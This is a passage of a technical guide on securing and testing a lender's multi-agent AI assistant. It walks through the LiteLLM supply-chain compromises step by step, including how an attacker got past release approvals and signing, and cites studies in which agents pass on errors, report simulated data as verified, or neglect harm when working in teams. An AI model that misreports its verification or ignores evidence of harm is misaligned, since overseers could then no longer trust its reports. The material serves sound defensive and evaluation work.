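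Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which matches SOCRadar's time of about 11:19 for PyPI's quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, cites a window of more than six hours from Google. LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal, so 40 minutes is probably the best figure for downloads from PyPI itself. But LiteLLM also tells users to check everything they installed until 16:00. A company searching its machines should use a similarly long window, because a cache could have supplied the packages after PyPI blocked them.

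### Where the figure of 2,500 organisations comes from

In August, after obtaining files that the attackers had collected, CloudSEK reported that malicious versions of LiteLLM and two scanners, Trivy and Checkmarx KICS, had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. Many reports give this as the number of organisations affected by the March attack on LiteLLM, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that the totals "are not a victim count".

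A similar count appeared a day later. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains. Hudson Rock's archive held 433,909 files and CloudSEK's about 434,000, so both companies probably examined the same material. If so, the second count is not independent confirmation of the first.

SOCRadar's dates show why the label "LiteLLM attack" is misleading. The attackers were already collecting data from 2,085 (95%) of the 2,188 organisations in its records before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared on 24 March. The other 103 first appear on that day. LiteLLM may have exposed some of the 2,085 a second time, but the 2,500 figure mostly reflects the compromise of Trivy.

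Later accounts dropped these qualifications. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reports that attackers harvested credentials from all 2,500 organisations in an attack on LiteLLM. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* describes the organisations as affected by the compromised library. An assessor can use the figure as a count of organisations potentially exposed in the whole campaign, but not as a count of confirmed victims of the LiteLLM attack.

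### October: an old key and an official release

Trend Micro points out that the March campaign did not specifically target AI systems. In October, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that the team deleted the file about three hours later. The team also noted that it needed to revoke the key but never revoked it, and the key still worked 136 days later.

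On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and took the agents' GitHub token. Proposing code changes requires few permissions, but this token came from the GitHub organisation owner's account and gave control of every repository. It also bypassed the extra login that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes. The attacker then ran jobs in internal repositories to copy more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

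The attacker next tried to make the release system build from a malicious repository. That change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally also needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device rule anyway. Some early coverage says the GitHub token leaked through server logs. LiteLLM believed this at first but corrected it on 23 October.

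LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with registry access. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four affected labels on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. Customers who used the private registry for the paid edition did not receive the malware.

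Like version 1.82.8, this release ran its malware whenever Python started, but it also searched the gateway's database for provider keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. One organisation can download a package many times, so this is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

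### Why the signature was valid

LiteLLM started signing its container images after the March attack. To sign a file, a publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. Users can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the secret key signed it.

Dholakia and Jaff expected signing to protect users if attackers stole publishing credentials, altered files in a registry or moved a version label to another file. Someone who does these things from outside the release system can't produce a valid signature. In October, however, the attacker controlled the release system, which built, signed and published the malicious version. A lender that followed LiteLLM's instructions for checking its images would have found a valid signature, which correctly identified LiteLLM's release system but didn't show who had chosen the code.

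A provenance record could have revealed the attack if it named the source repository and someone noticed that the name was wrong. GitGuardian describes the repository as a lookalike, so a quick glance might have missed the difference. Comparing the package with LiteLLM's official source is slower but more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the release system. LiteLLM made this comparison after March for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. In October, the same comparison would probably have shown files missing from the official source.

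### Controls that would have helped

| Control at the lender | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to an exact file | Yes | Yes |
| Signature or provenance check | Probably, if LiteLLM had already signed its packages | Signature: no. Provenance: only if it showed the wrong repository |
| Official container image | Yes, because it pinned its own dependencies | No, because four image labels delivered the malware |
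| One-day wait before updating | Yes | Yes |
| Separate keys | Partly: less to steal from each machine | Partly: the malware could still take every key in one gateway's database |
| Spending limits at the provider | Limits the bill but not the theft | Limits the bill but not the theft |
| Blocking unknown outbound addresses | Probably | Probably |

Pinning an image requires a checksum because labels can move. A label such as `main-stable` moves to each new release, and attackers can also move numbered labels, as they did in the Trivy attack. A lender that concluded from the March attack that official images were safe and then used `main-stable` could have installed the October malware.

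Separate keys make a theft easier to contain. The lender could use one Provider A key for borrowers' requests and another for its engineers' experiments, so that staff could cancel a stolen key without interrupting the other work. An attacker who broke into a gateway holding both keys could still steal both, so the lender would have to put them on different gateways to limit the loss. Staff would then have the extra work of updating two gateways.

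The lender should set spending limits with the model provider, since someone with a stolen provider key can bypass the gateway and its budgets. If the lender normally spends $100 a day and sets a daily limit of $150, it pays at most $450 when a thief goes unnoticed for a three-day weekend. However, a thief who uses up the day's $150 by 9 a.m. stops the assistant until the next day. Separate limits for each key would prevent a stolen experiment key from stopping the assistant.

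A gateway needs to contact only a few systems, mainly the model providers and its own database, so blocking unknown addresses is practical. In both attacks, the malware sent stolen data to outside domains with "litellm" in the name. If the March malware couldn't send the data there, it put it in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Blocking the gateway's access to GitHub would have prevented that too.

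### What LiteLLM changed after each attack

After the March security incident, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Mandiant, Google's security investigators. It pinned more of its build tools to fixed versions and ran build steps in separate environments. It also began replacing its stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones and planned a waiting period before upgrading its dependencies. The new build system had produced its first release, 1.83.0, by 30 March.

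These measures addressed the causes of the March attack. A scanner in its own environment can't read publishing credentials, and short-lived credentials are much less useful to a thief. But the October attacker didn't need to steal publishing credentials, because they could use stolen GitHub tokens to change and run the release system directly. The attacker got those tokens through an experimental agent platform outside that system, and better protection for the build steps didn't limit what an owner's token could do.

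After October, LiteLLM locked its public registries, removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking the tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its signing key on 23 October. In November it moved to keyless signing, which replaces the stored key with a short-lived certificate that identifies the automated release process. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows that users now check for a certificate from LiteLLM's release repository.

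Keyless signing leaves no long-term key for an attacker to steal. But it probably wouldn't have exposed the October release, because the attacker had changed the release repository and the certificate would still have named the expected process. A buyer should therefore ask LiteLLM whether one owner's account can still turn off the release restrictions, and whether approval again requires the device in the office.

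### How long to wait before updating

Waiting a day before installing each new release would have avoided all three malicious versions. A gateway that instead installed the newest version from PyPI once a day, at a random time, would have had a 2.8% chance of infection in March, when the malicious packages were available for 40 of the day's 1,440 minutes. In October, when the malware was available for 104 minutes, the chance was 7.2%. The chance of at least one infection across the two incidents was about 10%. A build system that installed the newest version every hour would certainly have received the October malware.

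Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in time. In March, a bug in the malware helped expose it, and malware without such a bug might go unnoticed for longer than a week.

Waiting to update also leaves known flaws open. On 15 October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that users should install a fix immediately. A lender that did so and pinned the fixed version would have been protected from those flaws and from the malicious release six days later. If it had instead waited until noon UTC on 21 October and installed the newest version from PyPI, it would have received the malware.

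LiteLLM (2026) argues that delay has become more dangerous because an attacker can give a published fix to an AI model and ask what flaw it repairs. The company now assumes that attacks begin after a release, rather than after a security notice as they used to. On 6 October, it started giving paying customers a critical fix through a private registry, and on 27 October it published the fix for everyone. The flaw affected only the paid edition. The embargo lasted a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to ensure that every customer had updated.

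Early access to fixes also makes the paid edition more attractive, so LiteLLM has a commercial interest in this argument. The company is considering how to include users of the free edition, but the lender can't yet rely on that. Going back to an older version has risks too. Version 1.106.2, which users could reinstall after the October attack, lacked the fix for the paid edition's flaw. Public users of that release series got the fix only in 1.106.5.

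The lender could wait a week for ordinary updates and keep the same-day review for urgent fixes. That review takes less time when the supplier offers a backport, which adds the fix to an older version without adding newer features. LiteLLM published its October fix for four release series.

Restricting who can connect to the gateway also makes a delay in fixing a login flaw less dangerous, because strangers can't reach the gateway to exploit the flaw. But the letters vendor's servers still need access, and an attacker who had taken over that sub-agent could use the flaw. So the lender should treat fixes for login flaws as urgent even though its gateway is on a private network.

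## Testing a chain of models and keeping it tested

Even if the lender pins every component, narrows every permission and locks down its gateway, its assistant could still give borrowers wrong answers. Testing each model on its own reveals only some of these errors, because in use each agent works from what another agent passes to it.

### How small error rates combine

Suppose a borrower's request takes four steps: the orchestrator's plan, the account look-up, the hardship decision and the letter. In separate tests, each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects them, all four steps are right in 0.95^4, or about 81%, of cases. At 300 requests a day, about 56 borrowers a day would get a wrong result.

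The steps may not fail independently. If every step failed on the same difficult 5% of requests, the chain would be right 95% of the time. If no two steps failed on the same request, it would be right 80% of the time. It could also do worse than 80%, because a step may handle another agent's output less well than the tidy examples in its own test.

A common remedy is a checker, a second model that reviews each result before the next step uses it. A checker that catches 80% of errors cuts a 5% error rate to 1%. But if half the errors come from blind spots that the checker shares with the model it reviews, it misses all of that half, or 2.5 percentage points. It catches 80% of the other half and misses 0.5 points, so 3% of results are still wrong.

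| | Errors left at each step | All four steps right | Wrong results in 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 5% | 81% | 56 |
| Checker catches 80% of all errors | 1% | 96% | 12 |
| Half the errors are shared blind spots | 3% | 89% | 34 |

Engineers who tested the checker only on mistakes they had invented might find that it catches 80% of them and never discover its blind spots. Checkers also reject some correct work. If four checkers each wrongly rejected 3% of good results, together they would hold up about 11% of sound requests.

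### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

Many failures start in the hand-offs between agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who classified failures in more than 200 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Problems with specifications made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and poor verification 21.3%. Testing one agent alone can't reveal misalignment between two. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone won't remove all of these failures, because some come from how the system divides its work.

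Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to see how errors spread (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The original error came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 of the 68, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

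The exact shares are uncertain because a language model did the annotation. In runs that also had human labels, the model placed the first error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct each other. But the results give the lender a specific question to test: whether a later agent uses evidence that an earlier one has made a mistake.

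Central checking seems to limit the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, using the same tools and computing budget for each. Across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately without checks, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. The lender's orchestrator would provide this benefit only if it examined the sub-agents' reports before combining them.

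Agents working together did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. The lender should therefore run its tests on a single agent too. If that agent did as well as the three together, the lender would have fewer hand-offs to test, but it would have to give one agent all the permissions it had divided among three.

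Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute some of the drawbacks of teamwork to the messages between agents, which compress what each agent knows. Caveats are easily lost this way. The hardship sub-agent might report that a borrower qualifies "if the termination letter is genuine", and add that the employer's name doesn't match the loan file. If the orchestrator shortens this to "qualifies", the letters sub-agent may tell the borrower that the lender has approved the request. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting system, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

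The lender can prevent this loss by giving each report a separate field for unresolved conditions. Ordinary code, not a model, would copy the field from one agent to the next and block any change to the ledger until an employee had cleared the conditions.

### When another provider's model is an independent check

The lender could have Provider B's model check the hardship decisions of Provider A's. The value of this check depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and the correlation between their errors is r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

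pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases. If the more accurate model errs only where the other one does, both are wrong in 5% of cases, ten times as many. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%.

Real models' errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the mistakes that remain may be ones a second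 model also makes.

Adding more checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. The models' errors may overlap less on questions with a clear answer.

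If every available model is wrong, no vote or router can pick a right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), and all 18 models in a coding test failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). For every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model tested was wrong on ten of them (12.7%). These counts are small, but they suggest that multiple-choice tests overstate how often at least one model in a group will be right, and most of the lender's work has no list of options.

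Studies of using different model families seem to disagree, mainly because researchers gave the second model different jobs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models judging answers that other models had written. Checking across families improved results more than self-checking or checking within a family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a model from the same family had written it. Maths and logic tasks gained the most from checking.

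Gorbett and colleagues instead had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims, so neither could favour its own work. They studied 15 open-weight models and read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as their replies. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared false acceptances was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Using a checker from a different family therefore seems to reduce the leniency that models show towards their own work, without removing gaps in knowledge that both models share. The lender should measure how often the pair it plans to use makes the same errors, since brand names are a poor guide to this.

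The model that checks the work also has to be capable. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining two models. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

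New evidence can improve a check more than a new model can. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can catch its own model's errors if it looks up a source or repeats a calculation for a specific claim. At the lender, two models from different providers could both read "any twelve months" in the hardship skill as a calendar year, and the second would approve the first one's mistake. Two models would also agree wrongly if both relied on the same faulty summary. A short program that counts skipped payments in the ledger over the past twelve months would catch the error whichever model made it. The lender should use such programs wherever a rule allows, and save the second provider's model for questions that code can't settle, such as whether a letter accurately describes the decision.

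### Fallbacks and unannounced substitutes

The gateway can replace a model automatically, so a model the lender hasn't approved may answer. Suppose Provider A is unavailable 1% of the time. The open-weight fallback would then handle about 1,100 of the lender's 109,500 requests a year. If the fallback got 15% of them wrong and Provider A's model got 5% wrong, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 5.1%. Staff who watched the monthly average would miss the problem. The gateway's log should therefore record which model answered each call, and staff should compare error rates by model.

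A fallback can also fail by replying in the wrong format. The orchestrator's code requires a fixed format, and smaller models don't always follow it. *MASLab* (2025) ran one multi-agent method on a small open-weight model and traced 22% to 57% of its failures, depending on the benchmark, to format errors.

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, and found that a provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26 runs, the code around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A distressed borrower's message could set off such a filter, so the lender should test that its own code then passes the conversation to an employee.

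Providers can change a model without changing its name. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an honest host may run the right model on different software or store its numbers less precisely to save money, while a dishonest host may supply another model and return the requested name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that the configuration behind a name can drift even when the name includes a date, so requesting a dated version does not fix the model in place as pinning a file would.

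Outside tests are poor at detecting small changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three methods on less precise versions of three models, and no method reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two of the models. However, the lender can check whether the assistant still makes the right decisions without identifying the model, by repeating a fixed set of its own cases. *Ventor-QTest* warns that a host could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The lender can make this harder by wording its cases like real requests and sending them among ordinary traffic.

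### The test procedure

Component tests come first because they take few resources and show which component is at fault. For each sub-agent, engineers write cases with known right answers, including borrowers who narrowly pass or narrowly fail each rule. They also give the sub-agent bad input, such as a report with a missing date, and check that it stops or asks for the date. They use the same cases to measure how many errors each checker catches and how much correct work it rejects.

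An end-to-end test starts with a borrower's message and ends with a test copy of the ledger and the letter. Whether it passes should depend on what the ledger contains, because an agent can report a change that never happened. In some test cases, engineers should plant an error in an early step and contradicting evidence in a later one. If the assistant completes the request anyway, it has the weakness that Wang, Wen and colleagues found.

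If the assistant were wrong 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 separate cases without an error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A clean run of 300 is therefore good evidence that its error rate is below 1%, at least for requests like those in the test. A clean run of 60 supports only a rate below about 5%.

If the lender has no answer key, it can adapt a method from Gorbett and colleagues. The lender asks two models separately whether a borrower qualifies and whether the same borrower does not qualify. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models give wrong answers that don't contradict each other.

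The next step is to test forced fallback, where the number of configurations grows quickly. Four agents that could each use any of three models give 3^4, or 81, configurations. If each of the six tool servers could also run its current or previous version, there would be 81 × 2^6, or 5,184. Testing each configuration on 300 cases would take more than 1.5 million runs.

The lender can start by excluding arrangements that its gateway can't produce. If each of the four agents uses either its usual model or the open-weight fallback, and all tool servers stay pinned, 2^4, or 16, arrangements remain. A complete outage at a provider affects every agent that uses it, so only four of the 16 are likely to last for long. The other 12 arise when a provider fails or recovers partway through a request. The lender can test every combination of models for every pair of agents with just the normal arrangement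 and four of those 12, each with one agent on its usual model and the other three on the fallback.

| Arrangement | Orchestrator and hardship | Accounts and letters | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Provider A | Provider B | 300 |
| Provider A out | Fallback | Provider B | 300 |
| Provider B out | Provider A | Fallback | 300 |
| Both out | Fallback | Fallback | 300 |
| Four mixed arrangements | One agent on its usual model, three on the fallback | As left | 60 each |
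| Total | | | 1,440 |

This plan can miss a fault that occurs only with three agents in one particular combination. It also covers only the conditions that engineers thought to vary. LiteLLM reports that in September 2026 one customer's gateways ran out of memory because a provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. A test that switched off only the provider would not have triggered the fault.

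Tests should also force a fallback in the middle of a conversation. In February, LiteLLM had a fault that a test of opening messages alone would have missed. First requests worked, but follow-up requests failed if the gateway sent them to a different account with the same provider, because they contained encrypted material that only the original account could use.

The lender can reduce both testing and risk by removing the fallback for hardship decisions. The orchestrator could instead tell the borrower that an employee will reply the next day. A day's delay does less harm than a wrong decision about a missed payment. The fallback could still answer questions about opening hours.

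### The caching fault of July 2026

A system that passes all these tests can change the next day. In July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM's gateway doubled or tripled some customers' spending while the answers stayed correct.

The fault involved prompt caching. An agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so a provider can save work by storing the part it has already processed. For Anthropic's Claude models, reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, while storing new text costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price. The provider can reuse the stored text only up to the first difference between the new request and the old one.

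In late May, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began inserting system instructions partway through conversations. Older Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service rejected requests that contained them. Claude Code normally works out what a model supports from its name, but some customers had given their models custom names. One customer wrote a workaround that moved the inserted instructions to the top of the request, and LiteLLM included it in version 1.91.0 on 4 July. This stopped the errors, but each inserted instruction, about one every three turns, now changed the beginning of the request, so the stored conversation after it could no longer be reused.

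Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Incident Report*, say that cache hits fell from about 90% to 25–45% for the customers who reported the problem, and their daily spending rose two- to threefold. The prices roughly explain the rise. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and the rest costs 1.25 times the normal price, the average price of a prompt with 90% cached is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25, or about 0.22 of normal. The average rises to 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%, so prompts would cost 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Total spending rose less, probably because the price of the models' replies hadn't changed.

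LiteLLM had tested the workaround only with single requests, which can't show the loss of a stored conversation. The reviewer saw a small change with passing tests, and LiteLLM's monitoring didn't measure cache reads. A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix two days later. It has since added a weekly test that runs long conversations against real providers and fails if spending, cache reads, delays or errors leave their usual range.

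A similar fault could affect the lender's decisions as well as its bill. If spending doubled from $100 to $200 a day, the lender would reach its $150 limit about three-quarters of the way through the day. Provider A would then refuse further requests and the gateway would send them to the fallback, so a model that nobody had tested for the task could be deciding hardship cases by evening.

A sudden fall in recorded spending can be as serious as a sudden rise. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes an upgrade on 4 June that removed the labels the company used to bill customers. FutureSearch, which sells access to research agents, charged nobody for six and a half days. In the last 24 hours before it found the fault, it served 74,636 model requests at a cost of about $1,508. Its tests had passed because they covered the function the upgrade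 was supposed to repair, and its alerts looked only for spending that rose too fast. The release notes had listed the change, but nobody at FutureSearch had noticed it.

The lender should set upper and lower limits on cost per request, cache hits, the share of calls that each model answers, and the share of hardship requests that the assistant approves. If the approval rate rises from 40% to 60% in a week, either the borrowers or the assistant's decisions have changed, and someone should read a sample of cases.

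### When to test again

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises retesting any agent that has received a software update, and points out that a new model version can change how the whole system behaves. The lender doesn't have to repeat all 1,440 runs after every change, but it should run some end-to-end cases each time.

| What changed | How the lender finds out | What to run again |
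|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider's notice; gateway log | Component tests for each agent that uses it; all end-to-end cases in the affected arrangements |
| Model behind the same name | Fixed cases each day; limits on approvals and cost | The same, once results move |
| Prompt or skill | The lender's own change record; checksum | Component tests for agents that use it; normal end-to-end cases |
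| Tool server or its descriptions | Checksum; supplier's notice | Component tests for agents that use it; end-to-end cases that read or change its data |
| Gateway version or routing rule | Release notes; the lender's own change record | Long conversations; forced fallback; cost and billing checks |
| Checker model | The lender's own change record | Catch rate and wrongful rejections; planted errors |

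A contract can require a provider to give notice of model changes, but the lender still needs the daily cases because the provider may not think a change is worth announcing. At 20 cases a day, the lender would probably notice a large change within a day or two, but it could miss a rise in errors from 5% to 7% for weeks.

A new checker needs its own measurements even if it is a better model. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) found that a method for estimating how often checkers go wrong could underestimate false acceptances in one model family and false rejections in another. The experiments covered only three families, but they are a good reason not to reuse an old checker's measurements for a new one.

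### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks relied on statistical models long before language models existed, and their supervisors have published guidance on the risks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 US guidance, known as SR 11-7. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

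The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. An opinion article in American Banker (2026) complains that this leaves bankers to deal with agentic AI on their own. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

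If a large bank had the lender's assistant, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that scored the borrower's risk, but not the language model that read the score or the simple program that counted skipped payments, even if all three contributed to the same decision. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors do not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of model risk results in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

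A lender not covered by the guidance can still use it as a checklist. Under the guidance, banks should judge each model by its complexity and by how much depends on its output, and test the most important ones hardest. They should normally validate a model before first use, by checking whether its design makes sense and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it afterwards. They should also assess the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions, which separate approvals miss.

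The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to force changes. A second language model can help these reviewers find errors, but it has no authority to stop a launch.

The agencies accept that a bank may never see the code or training data of a model it buys from a vendor, but they still expect the bank to validate the model. The lender is in that position with Provider A, so it has to validate mostly by checking outcomes. It could sample 50 hardship decisions a month, have an employee decide each one again without seeing the assistant's answer, and record which model and which version of the skill produced the assistant's answer whenever the two disagree.

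## Deciding who answers for work that several agents share

Suppose the employee who rechecks those 50 decisions finds that one was wrong. The lender's rule allows two skipped payments in any twelve months. A borrower skipped the payments due on 15 September and 15 October 2025, then asked on 2 November 2026 to skip the one due on 15 November. Both earlier payments were due more than a year before that one, so the assistant should have agreed. It refused, the lender collected $400, and the borrower's bank charged a $35 overdraft fee.

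The error began at the payment processor, whose tool server used to return the due date of each skipped payment. After an update, it returned the date the processor closed its own record, which was 20 November 2025 for both payments. The tool's description stayed the same, so its checksum did too. The accounts sub-agent reported two skips on 20 November 2025, the hardship sub-agent counted three skips within twelve months, and the orchestrator passed on the refusal. The lender's ledger still held the right dates, but no agent checked the processor's dates against them. An employee approved the collection because the amount and account number were correct.

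### Three questions about one wrong decision

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes causal responsibility (who or what caused the outcome), role-responsibility (whose tasks or duties covered it) and legal liability. For the lender, the questions are which agent caused the refusal, which person or team had a duty to prevent it, and which company must pay the $35.

The first question has several defensible answers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and notes that one failure can have several such steps. In this case, the processor's server could have returned due dates, the accounts sub-agent could have checked the ledger, or the hardship sub-agent could have stopped when it saw two monthly payments with the same date.

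Researchers use different rules to choose among such steps. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a rule for hand-offs in which the instruction is at fault if it already contained the decisive error, and the recipient is at fault if it departed from the instruction or added a new error. Under that rule, the hardship sub-agent is not at fault, because it applied the policy correctly to the dates it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the failure to a later agent if it had the job of catching the error and missed it. The lender therefore can't settle the cause until it knows who had the job of checking.

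Nobody had that job. The lender's engineers maintain the accounts sub-agent, loan servicing writes the hardship rules, and purchasing deals with the processor. There is a similar gap among the agents. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an orchestrator has nominal authority but little visibility into how its sub-agents reason, while a sub-agent controls its own part of the work without access to the wider context.

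Sometimes no agent is at fault. In a test case from *TRACE* (2026), a payment skill gave a limit of $50,000 where company policy said $25,000, so an agent sent a $45,000 invoice through without procurement review. The agent had followed its instructions, so it was more useful to ask who should have updated the skill file.

The borrower will ask the lender for the $35, because the borrower has no contract with the processor. Whether the lender can recover it depends on the lender's contract and the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies supplying tools to agents often fall outside the main roles in the EU's AI Act.

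### Why a team can miss what one agent would catch

People in a group are less likely to act on a problem when they think someone else might. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern among AI agents. It compared single agents with teams running the same model, across five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview.

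In their first task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the sick patients, which would have brought the average to $1,445 even if the program discharged everyone else. The agents had to decide which goal to miss.

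In the team version, a project-manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read every transcript and support each of its judgments with a quotation. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss sick patients, and tried to fix it. It also noted agents that left the repair to someone else or argued that the harm didn't need fixing. Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did.

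Across all five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points. Adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. This does not prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigned them.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap in several ways:

- **Group chat** let all nine agents talk to each other. It helped the two most capable models somewhat.
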